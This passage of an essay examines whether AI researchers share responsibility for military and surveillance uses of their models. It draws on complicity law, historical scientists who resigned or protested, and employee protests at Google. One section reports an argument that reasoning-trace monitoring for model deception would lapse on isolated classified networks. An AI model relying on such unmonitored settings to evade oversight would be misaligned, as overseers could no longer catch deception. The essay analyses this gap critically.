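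International courts have since argued about what a person who aids a crime must know or want. In *Furundžija* (1998), the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia drew on the Hamburg trial and required that the person's help had a substantial effect on the crime and that he knew he was helping. He did not have to know exactly which crime the principal intended, as long as he knew that one of several would probably be committed and one of them was. A researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance of a war crime does not know that one will probably be committed.

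In 2013 the tribunal's appeal judges added another requirement, that the help be specifically directed towards the crimes. Momčilo Perišić, the head of the Yugoslav army, had sent weapons, fuel and officers to the Bosnian Serb army. The judges acquitted him because nobody had shown that he specifically directed this help towards that army's atrocities rather than its war effort in general. Less than a year later, in *Šainović* (2014), a different panel said that specific direction had never been part of the law and returned to the test of knowledge and substantial effect.

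The International Criminal Court has its own rule under article 25 of its founding treaty, the Rome Statute. A person who aids a crime is guilty if he does so "for the purpose of facilitating" it, though lawyers dispute how strictly to read this phrase. The article also covers people who intentionally contribute to a crime by a group with a common purpose, and for them it can be enough to know that the group intends the crime.

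Suppose a company sells a targeting model to an army, learns from a reliable report that officers are using it to attack clinics, and keeps supplying it because the contract is profitable. Under *Šainović*, its executives could be guilty if the model had a substantial effect on the attacks. Under *Perišić*, they could argue that they were supporting the army's whole war effort, most of which was lawful. On a strict reading of the purpose rule, they could argue that they acted for profit and regretted the attacks.

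Specific direction would make it very easy for suppliers of general-purpose products to escape liability, because such products almost always have some lawful use. The purpose rule is similarly weak because a supplier's purpose is usually profit. Both are too lenient as moral tests. A shop assistant who sells a ladder to a man she knows to be a burglar can't excuse herself by saying she only wanted the commission.

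### The surveillance cases

Lawsuits against surveillance companies are the closest parallel to the case of an AI company that supplies a repressive government. In the Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026), members of Falun Gong, a Chinese religious movement, accused the American network equipment maker Cisco of helping China find and torture them. According to their complaint, Cisco won contracts for a surveillance system called the Golden Shield by promising to serve the campaign against Falun Gong, and described the movement's members as "viruses" in its own files. Its engineers in San Jose allegedly designed the system to identify individual believers by their internet activity, then maintained and expanded it.

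If this is true, Cisco's engineers built something much more specific than a general-purpose model. But no court has tried the allegations. The plaintiffs sued in 2011, a district judge dismissed the case in 2014, and an appeals court revived it in 2023. On 23 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against the plaintiffs, six to three. The majority held that judges may not create new rights to sue for violations of international law under the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, because that is a job for Congress. Eight of the nine justices also agreed that a separate statute on torture does not allow victims to sue people who only aided the torture. The court sent the case back to the appeals court and directed that the claims against Cisco under the 1789 statute be dismissed.

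The justices did not find that Cisco was innocent, or that helping a torturer is lawful. Justice Sonia Sotomayor noted in her dissent that Cisco had not disputed that international law recognises liability for aiding such crimes. David Scheffer, a former American ambassador for war crimes issues who had joined a brief for the plaintiffs, complained in a Council on Foreign Relations article that the ruling prevents any effective examination of the claims under federal law.

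French prosecutions have gone further, but slowly. In 2007 the company Amesys sold Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya a system for intercepting communications, and human rights groups filed a criminal complaint in 2011. In 2021 investigating judges charged the company, two executives and two employees with complicity in torture, according to TRIAL International's *Amesys and two of its executives*. The Paris Court of Appeal upheld the charges against the company and the executives in November 2022 but dropped those against the employees. By April 2025 the judges had appointed a technical expert, but the case had not come to trial.

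The 2022 ruling only allowed an investigation to continue. FIDH, the human rights federation that brought the complaint with a French partner, overstated the ruling's significance by welcoming it as proof that surveillance companies can no longer use ignorance as an excuse.

In the related case against Nexa, which took over from Amesys and sold equipment to Egypt, the company says the appeal court dropped the charge (Nexa Technologies, 2024). It says the system it sold recorded which internet addresses were in contact, but not the content of messages or precise locations, and that the sale went through French export controls. These are the company's explanations for the decision, and the court may have had other reasons.

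Suppliers still face greater legal risk in France. As of 2025, France had opened at least thirteen criminal proceedings against companies and executives for complicity in international crimes, according to *Lafarge trial*. The Lafarge case concerns a cement company that paid armed groups in Syria, including the Islamic State. France's highest criminal court held in 2021 that a person who knows about the crimes and helps can be an accomplice without sharing the perpetrator's aim. Complicity would be harder to establish if the supplier's customer were an army with both lawful and unlawful operations.

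An ordinary AI researcher faces very little legal risk under any of these laws. She doesn't choose customers, she rarely knows about a particular crime, and her effect on it would be almost impossible to prove. The plaintiffs in the Cisco case did not sue the engineers in San Jose, and the French court dropped the charges against Amesys's employees. An American prosecutor would also have to charge her with helping the prosecutor's own government. But courts require so much proof because they can take away a person's money or freedom. A researcher deciding whether to stay in her job doesn't need proof beyond reasonable doubt, and can reasonably hold herself to a stricter standard than a court would.

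### How developers see later uses

Many developers don't think later uses of their work are their responsibility. David Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects for "Dislocated Accountabilities in the 'AI Supply Chain'" (2023). Under guidelines on responsible AI, engineers are supposed to consider questions such as how a system might harm people, but those interviewed often said that such questions were beyond their power, their ability or their job.

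Widder and Nafus trace this partly to the way people build software. An engineer assembles a system from parts others wrote and passes it on to people who will add their own. Large projects are possible because she needn't understand how the earlier parts work or what the later ones are for. But this division of work also lets each person assume that somebody earlier or later in the chain will deal with the harm. It keeps unwelcome facts from reaching people, so they don't have to avoid those facts deliberately.

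In "It's About Power" (2023), Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21 about their ethical concerns at work, which included military uses and surveillance. Many had noticed a problem but could do little about it, because they feared for their jobs or visas, or because the company had no reason to listen.

Neither study can show how common these attitudes are. People with ethical worries are more likely to answer a survey about them, and 27 interviews are too few to represent the profession. Widder and his colleagues also did this research before the large laboratories signed their classified agreements. But the two studies suggest that giving engineers more information would help only some of them. An engineer who thinks later uses are someone else's business may ignore the information, and one who already knows about those uses may have no way to act on that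 knowledge.

### What a supplier can see on a classified network

Even a determined engineer cannot see how a model is used on a classified network. Alex Turner, a research scientist who left Google DeepMind over its Pentagon agreement, says managers tried to reassure staff about this by telling them the Pentagon would get "only API access". An API (application programming interface) is a channel through which one program sends requests to another. When an ordinary customer uses a model through an API, each request goes to the company's own servers, where the company can scan it and block the customer if necessary.

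Turner thinks the phrase was misleading. A commander planning a secret mission would not send the details to Google's ordinary servers. Turner guesses that Google delivers one or more machines to a secure government computing centre with no connection to Google, and that the military's programs send their requests to those machines. This would technically be API access, but Google would see none of the requests.

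Turner presents this as an inference, and there are good reasons to believe it. Turner points out that the Pentagon's security rules require classified systems to be isolated from commercial ones, and the court found much the same arrangement at Anthropic for Claude Gov. But company staff may still be able to look inside an isolated system. OpenAI says its security-cleared staff will help oversee its classified models. Public accounts of Google's agreement don't settle whether it has similar staff inside the network.

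Turner also infers that Google's safety methods would stop working there. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and engineers can read it for signs that the model is deceiving its users. Turner expects any serious argument that Gemini is safe to depend on this kind of monitoring, and doubts that the military will have people trained to do it unless it makes a special effort. If Turner is right, a safety researcher who designed the monitoring knows, without seeing a single prompt, that it may be missing where mistakes could be most dangerous.

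The kind of contract also affects how much warning a company gets. Turner notes that Google stopped bidding for a military drone contract, apparently after an ethics review. Reviewers can object to a drone contract because they can see what it is for. Under an agreement for any lawful use, the Pentagon can start using Gemini for a new purpose without asking Google, so reviewers may have no proposal to assess.

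### Does a blindfold absolve?

Turner most sharply criticizes senior Google researchers who had pledged in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner writes that "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility", rejecting the defense they might offer that the agreement merely fails to rule such weapons out and that nobody knows whether the Pentagon will use Gemini for them.

This argument is convincing when applied to people who agreed to remain ignorant. A man who gets drunk and then drives home can't excuse himself by saying he was too drunk to see the pedestrian, because he was sober when he chose to drink. Similarly, executives who sign a classified agreement know beforehand who the customer is, what it has asked for, and that they won't be able to check afterwards. If they sign without asking for an inspector with clearance or a promise that the customer will report misuse,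 they are partly to blame for what they later fail to discover.

They can reply that an army cannot let a software company read its war plans, so secrecy alone doesn't suggest that it is hiding something shameful. Turner accepts this and drafted a proposal for audits that would respect the need for secrecy, but concedes that the Pentagon would have refused the terms. A supplier can still decline to sell to a customer that refuses every form of checking. Executives who sell anyway have decided to trust the customer, and they are responsible for whether that trust was reasonable.

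The claim is too strong if it means that ignorance makes no difference. Suppose two executives keep supplying a model to armies in different wars. One has a reliable report that officers are using the model to attack clinics, and the other has only a general worry. The executive with the report is clearly worse, even if officers are using the model this way in both wars.

It is also weaker against the pretraining researcher, who did not negotiate the agreement and may have learned about it from a newspaper. She is responsible for what she does with the information she can get. She can read the published terms and ask whether any colleague with clearance reviews how the military uses the model. She can also ask about filters. If the government asks Google to adjust them, Google's engineers will have to do at least some of the work, so someone at the company will know what the government wanted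 to unblock.

Outsiders sometimes discover what a supplier has missed, as when journalists revealed in 2025 what Israel's Unit 8200 was storing on Microsoft's cloud. But a researcher should be careful about taking comfort from the absence of such evidence. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that a customer is seriously misusing the model. On an ordinary commercial service, where the company would detect such misuse 70% of the time, a year without any reports should lower her estimate to about 7%. On a classified network, where she might have a 2% chance of ever hearing about it, a year without reports should lower it only to 19.7%.

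## What did scientists and engineers before AI do, and on what evidence?

Scientists faced decisions like this long before AI companies existed. Some worked in secret laboratories, and others for companies that sold ordinary products through barely supervised distributors. The best-documented cases run from the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb in the Second World War, to Ronald Reagan's missile shield in the 1980s. The evidence people acted on ranged from a friend's word to a photocopied delivery note.

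### Joseph Rotblat and the German bomb

Joseph Rotblat was a Polish physicist who went to Liverpool in 1939 to work with James Chadwick. He had already realised a nuclear bomb might be possible, and he hated the idea. In the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, recorded in 1989, he told the historian Martin Sherwin that he had asked his old professor in Poland whether to work on one. The professor said he wouldn't do so himself, but Rotblat had to follow his own conscience. Germany then overran Poland within weeks. Rotblat decided the Allies needed a bomb to deter Hitler from using one, and he suggested the work to Chadwick. In January 1944 he joined the British team at Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bomb.

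Rotblat soon began to doubt that he should be there. The Americans needed so much money and so many people that he could not see how Germany could build a bomb in the middle of a war. He recalls in *Rotblat Account* that General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, said over dinner at the Chadwicks' house in March that "the real purpose in making the bomb was to subdue the Soviets". The Soviet Union was an ally at the time, and thousands of Russians were dying every day on the Eastern Front. But Rotblat couldn't rule out that the Germans had found a short cut, so he stayed. By his account, he decided to leave after Chadwick told him in October that, according to Allied intelligence, the Germans were not working on a bomb.

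Rotblat had only Chadwick's word for this, though Chadwick headed the British mission and often saw secret intelligence. The date surprised Sherwin, because Allied investigators did not get direct evidence from German laboratories until later that autumn. Rotblat insisted on the date, and what Chadwick told him was correct. Rotblat's memory of the dinner is less reliable. In the interview, he said Groves had called subduing the Russians one purpose of the project, a much weaker claim than calling it the real purpose. Whichever Groves said, the remark can't have been enough on its own to make Rotblat leave, since he kept working on the project for months after hearing it.

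Rotblat tried very little before he resigned. He may have mentioned Groves's remark to one colleague, and he never took his worries to Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director. When he told Chadwick that he wanted to leave, the laboratory's intelligence chief produced a thick file of allegations that he planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat could disprove them because the file included dates and places that were easy to check. The intelligence chief conceded that the file was worthless but still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. Colleagues heard that he was leaving because he was worried about his wife in Poland, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

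The project went on without him. It lost only one physicist from a staff of thousands, and because he had to keep quiet, his departure could not persuade anyone else. He moved into medical physics and later helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament. He and Pugwash shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize.

Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports a less heroic account by Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, who argues that the project partly pushed Rotblat out. Rotblat had refused to become a British citizen, and a quarrel between Groves and the British over French scientists gave Chadwick a reason to remove foreigners from his team. Brown also notes that Rotblat spent several years after the war teaching nuclear physics to people he knew would work on Britain's own atomic programme. Rotblat himself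 warned in 1985 that he had left out personal matters of some importance.

This makes him a weaker example of someone who gave up a secure place for his principles, but it doesn't make his reasoning worse. He had joined to deter a German bomb, and when he learned that there wasn't one, he had no reason to continue, whatever Chadwick wanted.

Rotblat also tried to explain why others stayed. Many were curious to see whether their calculations were right, and wanted to postpone any debate until after the first test. Others thought the bomb would save American lives in the war against Japan, and some feared for their careers. He believed these groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let somebody else decide how to use their work.

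### The colleagues who stayed and objected

Some scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory objected but stayed. By June 1945 Germany had surrendered, so everyone knew the original reason for the bomb was gone. On 1 June an official committee concluded that the United States should drop the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017). Arthur Compton, who oversaw the laboratory, told its scientists about this conclusion.

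Seven of them, led by the physicist James Franck, replied within days. The group included Leo Szilard, who had helped start the American project because he feared a German bomb. They wrote as "a small group of citizens cognizant of a grave danger" that the rest of humanity knew nothing about. In *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), they argued mostly on strategic grounds and said comparatively little about Japanese civilians.

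In the Franck Report, Manhattan Project scientists argued that the United States could not keep the science behind the atomic bomb secret for more than a few years. Once other countries had the bomb, no defence would protect American cities, so the country's safety would depend on an international agreement. But other countries would be unlikely to trust a government that had built such a weapon in secret and used it without warning. The scientists therefore proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations. If Japan still refused to surrender, the United States might then use the bomb if the United Nations and the American public approved.

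The Franck Report also argued that if no international agreement was possible, the government should delay even a demonstration of the bomb, because an arms race would begin the next morning and America would benefit from a longer head start. This advice was harder to follow because it depended on a political forecast that the scientists had no special ability to make. They were better at forecasting the science. They thought other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American lead, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

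The report changed nothing before the bombing. Military censors inked out part of it and changed "million" to "thousand" where the scientists had called the bomb a million times more destructive than a rocket. A panel of senior scientists that included Oppenheimer and Compton advised that no demonstration was likely to end the war. In July Szilard circulated a petition that asked President Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had rejected them. About 70 people at the Chicago laboratory signed it. Szilard sent it through official channels, and Truman almost certainly did not see it before the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

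Compton also had 150 of the Chicago scientists polled that month. The most popular option, with 46%, was a "military demonstration" in Japan and then another chance to surrender before full use of the weapon. Another 26% wanted a demonstration in America with Japanese observers. A military demonstration in Japan could mean anything from a blast over an empty bay to the destruction of a city, so the two figures don't show that nearly three quarters agreed with Franck. A researcher who wants to show that her colleagues share her objection would need a less ambiguous question.

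The scientists who stayed had more influence after the war. They formed groups that merged into the Federation of American Scientists, and their lobbying helped persuade Congress to put atomic energy under civilian control in 1946. Glenn Seaborg, who had signed Franck's report, later chaired the commission that ran the country's nuclear weapons production, so his dissent did not end his career. But Kutz would still count the signatories as participants in the bombing, because they kept doing their jobs after objecting to it.

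A mass resignation in June 1945 might not have prevented the use of the bomb. The Chicago laboratory had largely finished its part of the work, so by the time its scientists learned how the government planned to use the bomb, they had lost most of their power to delay it.

### Norbert Wiener's refusal

During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked on aiming guns at fast aircraft and developed a prototype for an automatic anti-aircraft gun, according to *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies*. After the war, a researcher working on guided missiles at an aircraft company asked for a copy of a paper Wiener had written for the government. Wiener refused and published his reply as an open letter, *A Scientist Rebels* (Wiener, 1947).

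He had no inside information about the missile project and relied on what the government had done with the last weapon scientists gave it. After Hiroshima and Nagasaki, he wrote, providing information was "not a necessarily innocent act". He also believed that the scientists who built the bomb had put unlimited power in the hands of the people they trusted least. Since he didn't work for the aircraft company, he had no employer to persuade, and he took his objection straight to the public.

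Wiener's refusal could not stop anyone from reading the paper. The government owned it, and he told the researcher to ask the government for it. He admitted he could only protest "pro forma", but he welcomed the chance to raise the question in public. He also said he did not expect to publish any future work that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists".

In *Pure Science*, an article in a Trotskyist newspaper, Fenwick (1947) praised Wiener's refusal as honourable but thought his critics had the better logic. Wiener's later work shows how hard it was to keep such a promise. In 1948 he published *Cybernetics*, a general theory of control and communication that could help a missile engineer as easily as a biologist. He acknowledged in the introduction that scientists who suppressed such ideas would only leave them to the least responsible engineers. George's older colleague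 had used much the same argument to get him into the weapons laboratory.

Wiener was also too confident about missiles. He wrote that their only practical use was to "kill foreign civilians indiscriminately", but engineers later made missiles that could hit a single building or shoot down a bomber. His argument based on the customer's record has held up better, and a researcher can use it without access to secret plans or classified networks.

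### The Polaroid workers

Caroline Hunter was a chemist at Polaroid, the instant camera company, in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Ken Williams, whom she later married, was a photographer there. On their way to lunch one day in 1970, they noticed an identity card with a colleague's face, an African name and a reference to a South African mining department. Neither had known that Polaroid did business in South Africa, Hunter recalled on Democracy Now!'s *Polaroid & Apartheid* (2013).

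She had learned about apartheid at school, and the two of them now looked into what Polaroid sold in South Africa. The government there required Black people to carry passbooks, which controlled where they could live and work, and the police could imprison anyone who failed to produce one. Polaroid made instant film and the ID-2, a machine that photographed a person and issued a plastic identity card.

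At first the workers claimed more than they could prove. Rubenzahl (1971) wrote in *Polaroid Fires Workers*, an article in an activist magazine, that South Africa was using the ID-2 to produce 15 million passbooks. Polaroid denied this in a memo of 6 October 1970, but admitted that its South African distributor, Frank & Hirsch, had sold the machines to employers and to the country's army and air force. In a second memo, on 21 October, Polaroid said that it would stop selling any product, including film, that might be used in the passbook programme. Contreas (1971), in *Actions at Polaroid*, considers the two memos contradictory, but they don't quite conflict, because the first concerned the ID-2 and the second extended an existing ban to film. Still, managers would have had little reason to extend the ban if they had been sure that nobody was using Polaroid film in passbooks.

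Hunter and Williams began by asking what Polaroid was doing in South Africa. They handed out flyers on 5 October and asked to meet the company's leaders, who refused, according to Jovonna Jones, a scholar of Black photography. They formed the Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement and demanded that Polaroid leave South Africa, publicly condemn apartheid and give its South African profits to liberation movements. The Harvard Crimson reported that more than 200 people, mostly employees, joined a rally that month (*Polaroid Stops Selling Its Film Products To South Africa*, 1970). On 27 October, the movement called for a worldwide boycott.

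Williams lost his job early in the campaign. He said managers had threatened him on 9 October, while Polaroid said he had resigned. On 3 February 1971 he and Hunter testified against the company at the United Nations. Six days later Polaroid told its staff that public support for a boycott was misconduct. According to Rubenzahl, it suspended Hunter and Clyde Walton, a colleague in the sales department, the next day and fired them on 24 February. Hunter said losing her job gave her more time for the campaign.

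Meanwhile, Polaroid had sent four employees, none of them from the workers' movement, to South Africa to ask whether it should leave. They reported that people wanted the company to stay and improve education and pay. But according to a documentary shown by Democracy Now!, calling for foreign companies to withdraw was a crime in South Africa and could carry the death penalty. Workers who wanted Polaroid to leave had good reason to say it should stay, so the team learned almost nothing about what they wanted.

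In January 1971 Polaroid announced what it called an "experiment". It would stay in South Africa, help raise the wages of Black workers at its distributor, Frank & Hirsch, and pay for training and education. Frank & Hirsch would stop selling to the government. The plan's weakness was that Polaroid trusted the distributor to enforce a ban that would cost the distributor money.

The evidence that the ban had failed came from Indrus Naidoo, a former Frank & Hirsch employee, who arranged for a copy of a delivery note to reach the United States in October 1975. The note listed Polaroid film for the Bantu Reference Bureau in Pretoria, the office that ran the passbook system. The copy was unsigned because it was made before the delivery, so by itself it showed only an order, not a completed sale. The magazine *Southern Africa* (1978) reports that the Boston Globe publicised Naidoo's evidence in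 November 1977 and that Polaroid sent investigators, who confirmed that Frank & Hirsch had been hiding the sales. The distributor billed the sales through a Johannesburg drugstore and delivered the film in unmarked cartons.

Polaroid ended its business in South Africa on 21 November 1977, seven years after the first flyers. Its managers denied knowing about the sales, according to GBH's *Robert Lenzner uncovers the Polaroid scandal in South Africa*. Even if that is true, their ignorance is hard to excuse, because their employees had warned them about passbooks in 1970 and they relied on a distributor that could easily deceive them.

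Staying for years did have some effect. *Southern Africa* complains that the experiment gave other American companies a standard defence for remaining, and that the State Department recommended it to them. *The World Is Watching* (2015) argues that the experiment also led companies to question their presence in South Africa and inspired students to campaign for divestment. Both may be right, since a company that publicly promises to do good in a country invites people to check whether it has.

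The withdrawal was also a limited victory. Polaroid's South African sales were worth less than $5 million a year, so leaving cost it little, and it did not tell distributors in other countries to stop supplying South Africa. The workers got their employer to stop contributing to the passbooks, but the government kept the pass laws until 1986. That is about as much as employees can expect to achieve when a government has other suppliers.

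### David Parnas and the missile shield

David Parnas, a software engineer based in Canada, had advised the US Navy on programs for military aircraft. In 1985 the Pentagon appointed him to a panel on computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet nuclear missiles. The panel paid $1,000 a day. Parnas resigned, though he did not oppose military work and said so at the time.

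Parnas's evidence was his own knowledge of software. The missile shield's computers would have to pick out real warheads among decoys and aim weapons at them within minutes. The Soviet Union would choose the form of the attack and try to confuse the system, so engineers could not know exactly what the program needed to do. Large programs normally become reliable because people use them and correct the errors they find, but nobody could rehearse a full nuclear attack or have time to correct an error during one. Parnas concluded that the United States could never have good grounds for trusting the system, even if it happened to work.

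This mattered because Reagan had promised to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". If the Americans couldn't trust the shield, they would keep their missiles, and the Soviets, who couldn't be sure it would fail, would build more. Parnas thought the public was paying for safety the programme could not deliver.

He attended the panel's first meeting, then wrote down his objections and asked other scientists to find mistakes in them. By his account, they did not dispute his technical conclusions but told him the money would be good for computer science. Others said the government had already decided and his resignation would not stop it. He replied that his decision not to drop litter would not clean the streets either, but that streets stay clean only if people decide not to litter. He resigned on 28 June 1985 and published his reasons in *American Scientist* later that year.

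The rest of the panel disagreed with him. It reported that engineers could build the software if they divided the system into parts that worked mostly on their own, since they could test smaller parts more thoroughly. This was a serious answer, and an imperfect shield might still deter an attacker who could not tell which missiles would get through. But Reagan's promise required a reliable shield, because a country can't give up its own missiles if its shield might fail. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment judged that such a system had a significant chance of failing catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war.

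Other scientists refused money from the Strategic Defense Initiative before they had received any. In 1985, physicists at Cornell University and the University of Illinois began circulating a pledge not to seek or accept this funding. By the following spring, the organisers counted more than 6,000 signatures from academic scientists and engineers, many of them graduate students. They said the signatories included more than half of the professors in the country's twenty leading physics departments.

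The pledge probably did little to deprive the programme of researchers. Many signatories would never have applied, and officials said they had more applicants than they could fund. The pledge was more useful as information for members of Congress, who could dismiss one consultant more easily than thousands of scientists turning down money for their own field. The United States never built the shield Reagan had described, but the cost, the difficulty of the physics and the end of the Cold War were all factors, and nobody can say how much the objectors contributed.

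### Purpose, proof of use and false claims

| Case | Deciding evidence | Action | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotblat | Chadwick's word that Germany had no bomb project | Left in silence | Nothing visible in the project |
| Franck and Szilard | Official news of the plan to bomb Japan | Stayed and objected | Nothing before Hiroshima |
| Wiener | The government's record with the atomic bomb | Refused in public | Public debate, but no loss to the missile project |
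| Hunter and Williams | An identity card and their own research | Campaigned until they lost their jobs | Restrictions in 1970 and 1971, withdrawal in 1977 |
| Parnas | His knowledge of software | Resigned and explained why | Public debate, while the panel continued |

Rotblat left because his one reason for joining had gone, so he didn't need to know which city the Americans would bomb. In effect he had an exit condition, a fact that a person decides in advance will make them leave. This let him decide in a laboratory where he could not have investigated much for himself. Leaving by mistake would also have done fairly little harm, because if Chadwick had been wrong about Germany, thousands of other people would still have been working on the Allied bomb.

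Wiener's reason was close to Rotblat's, but Wiener judged the missile project's purpose from the government's past conduct. Past conduct is weaker evidence about a particular project, because a government can behave differently next time, but it is available much earlier, before anyone has built the weapon.

The Polaroid case depended on proof of use, which Hunter and Williams did not have when they started. They had a reasonable suspicion, and Polaroid kept changing its account. The proof was a delivery note that emerged years after they had lost their jobs. It came from Naidoo, who had worked for the distributor, Frank & Hirsch, and had been much closer to the customer than a chemist in Massachusetts. The note was damaging largely because Polaroid had publicly promised to stop such sales. If Hunter and Williams had waited for it before acting, there might have been no ban for Frank & Hirsch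 to break.

A researcher whose model runs on a classified network may wait even longer for proof of its use. She could still do what the campaign did earlier and press her employer for a specific public promise, which would make any later leak harder to explain away.

Parnas left over claims he thought were false. Technical staff are well placed to use this kind of evidence because they can often judge for themselves whether a product does what their employer says. Secrecy is also less of an obstacle, since Parnas needed to know only the system's general requirements, not the battle plans. But such an objection, like Anthropic's to autonomous weapons, leaves open whether the product would be good if it worked. Parnas's objection was more durable than Anthropic's because he thought no amount of progress would let anyone test the shield properly.

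Polaroid was the only case in which the customer lost a supplier. The campaign there had advantages that the physicists lacked. Polaroid sold cameras to the public, so a boycott could hurt it, and the business in dispute was small. The workers could also hand out leaflets about what they knew, whereas Rotblat would have committed a crime by publishing what he knew about the bomb.

### Who gets remembered

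These cases are a biased sample. Rotblat's story became public only because an editor pressed him, forty years later, to write it down. The Nuclear Museum calls him the only scientist who left the Manhattan Project for moral reasons, but its staff can know only about people who gave that reason and left a record. The project told Rotblat to give a false reason for leaving and could have told others to do the same. People who refused to join are even easier to miss. The physicist Lise Meitner turned down an invitation to work on the bomb, and historians know about it mainly because she was already famous.

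Even people who work at a company during a public protest by its employees can be unaware of it. Jones came across an interview with a Black employee who had worked at Polaroid from 1961 into the 1980s, remembered it as a decent company, and had never heard of the workers' movement. *Polaroid in Südafrika* (Jelonnek, 2019) notes that the movement was probably small, and Polaroid's president, Edwin Land, dismissed it as having "two or three people". Land may have been nearly right about its size, but people now remember the movement because Polaroid eventually gave in, and a similar group at a company that never gave in would be much harder to find.

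People who left for a bad reason are also likely to go unrecorded. Suppose 40 engineers resign because they suspect a customer is misusing their work, and only 10 of them are right. Journalists later write about eight of those 10, but only one of the other 30. Anyone who reads the articles will conclude that eight out of nine such resignations were justified, when the true figure was one in four.

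The historical record is also a biased sample of those who stayed. If an engineer quietly talks her manager out of a harmful contract, historians have no contract to find, and she may have promised never to discuss it. If she instead stays for twenty years, tells herself that she is a moderating influence and changes nothing, she will probably leave no record either. The historical cases therefore can't show whether leaving usually works better than staying.

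## What have protest and resignation at AI companies achieved since 2018?

In 2018, Google's employees got the company to give up a Pentagon contract in about three months, whereas Polaroid's workers had waited seven years for their company to leave South Africa. Engineers at technology companies have rarely managed anything similar since, although for a while it looked as though they could veto military work.

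### Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to identify objects in drone footage automatically, so that analysts didn't have to watch all of it. Google supplied some of the software through another contractor. Most Google employees learned about this in March 2018, when Gizmodo reported it. In April, employees wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google "should not be in the business of war", and asked him to cancel the project and promise never to build technology for warfare. About 4,000 people eventually signed the letter, and around a dozen resigned.

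Google replied that its software only flagged images for people to review and was for "non-offensive uses". That may have been accurate, but an analyst could use a flagged image to help choose a target. Google wanted Laura Nolan, a senior engineer in Dublin, to help with the computer systems behind the project. She never worked on image recognition, but she resigned because she thought she would still be helping the army to kill people.

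On 1 June, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told employees the company would not renew the contract when it expired the following March. According to Gizmodo, she said the backlash had been terrible for the company. This is unusually good evidence that a protest worked, because the executive who gave up the contract named the protest as a reason. Google also stood to lose little money at the time. Executives had told staff the contract was worth $9 million, although internal emails showed they hoped it would grow to $250 million a year.

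The protest ended Google's involvement in Maven, but the Pentagon continued the project with other suppliers. Palantir took over much of the work, and Microsoft and Amazon won subcontracts worth about $50 million. Eight years later, the system was running ChatGPT and Grok. Nobody has shown that the protest spared anyone the military would have attacked with Maven's help, or measured how much time the Pentagon lost by changing suppliers.

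That year, nine engineers in Google's cloud division refused to build an "air gap", Bloomberg reported. The feature isolates a customer's machines from every other network, and Google needed it to win classified contracts. Google postponed the feature but later built an air-gapped cloud, which it now sells, so the refusal only delayed the military work.

The protest's longest-lasting result was Google's set of AI principles, whose promises about weapons and surveillance stayed in place for more than six years. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked some of the necessary government certifications. Either reason might have been enough. Google still took on some military work while the principles were in force, winning a share of the successor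 contract in 2022.

The protest against Project Maven at Google encouraged employees at other companies. Meredith Whittaker, who led Google's Open Research group and helped organise a mass staff walkout, told Fortune that people were beginning to say they didn't want to be "complicit". By then, workers at Microsoft were objecting to building technology for warfare, and a group at Salesforce was lobbying managers to end the company's work with the US border agency.

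### The censored search engine

In August 2018 The Intercept revealed that Google was secretly developing a search engine for China, code-named Dragonfly, that would hide results the Chinese government disliked. Jack Poulson, a research scientist, worked on making Google's ordinary search more accurate. His position was similar to a pretraining researcher's, because general improvements to search could end up in the censored version. He raised his concerns with his managers and left at the end of August. He believed that about five people resigned over Dragonfly, while about 1,400 signed a letter asking for more information about the ethics of their work.

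A Google executive told the US Senate in July 2019 that the company had ended Dragonfly. The protesters can claim some credit, but so can Vice President Mike Pence, who had publicly called on Google to stop, and Google's privacy staff, who had discovered that the Dragonfly team was studying real searches by people in China without the usual review. According to The Intercept, the team then lost access to that data and could not make much progress without it. The privacy staff's internal complaint may have damaged Dragonfly more than any resignation did.

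Poulson's departure mattered more for what he did afterwards. He explained his reasons to senators and founded Tech Inquiry, a group that searches procurement records and uncovered Microsoft's and Amazon's Maven subcontracts. He also reported on OpenAI's contract with Cyber Command. A resignation can therefore have effects years later, but only if the person keeps working on the subject.

### Project Nimbus

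In 2021 Google and Amazon signed a $1.2 billion contract, Project Nimbus, to provide Israel's government with data centres and cloud computing. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that the contract forbids both companies from shutting down their services in Israel or denying them to particular government bodies. A Google executive who agreed with the Nimbus protesters would therefore have had to break the contract to withdraw, whereas Greene could end Google's part in Maven by letting its contract expire.

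In April 2024, during the war in Gaza, employees sat in at Google's offices in New York and California to protest its cloud contract with the Israeli government. Police arrested nine of them. Google kept the contract and fired 28 people the next day, and the organisers put the eventual total at about 50. The company said that everyone it dismissed had taken part in disrupting its offices, while the organisers said that some had only been nearby.

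About 200 people at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, signed a letter asking the laboratory's leaders to end its military contracts. Engadget's *DeepMind workers urge Google to drop military contracts* quotes one who complained that they had "received no meaningful response from leadership". The employees were asking Google to keep a promise it made when it bought DeepMind in 2014, that nobody would use the laboratory's technology for military or surveillance purposes.

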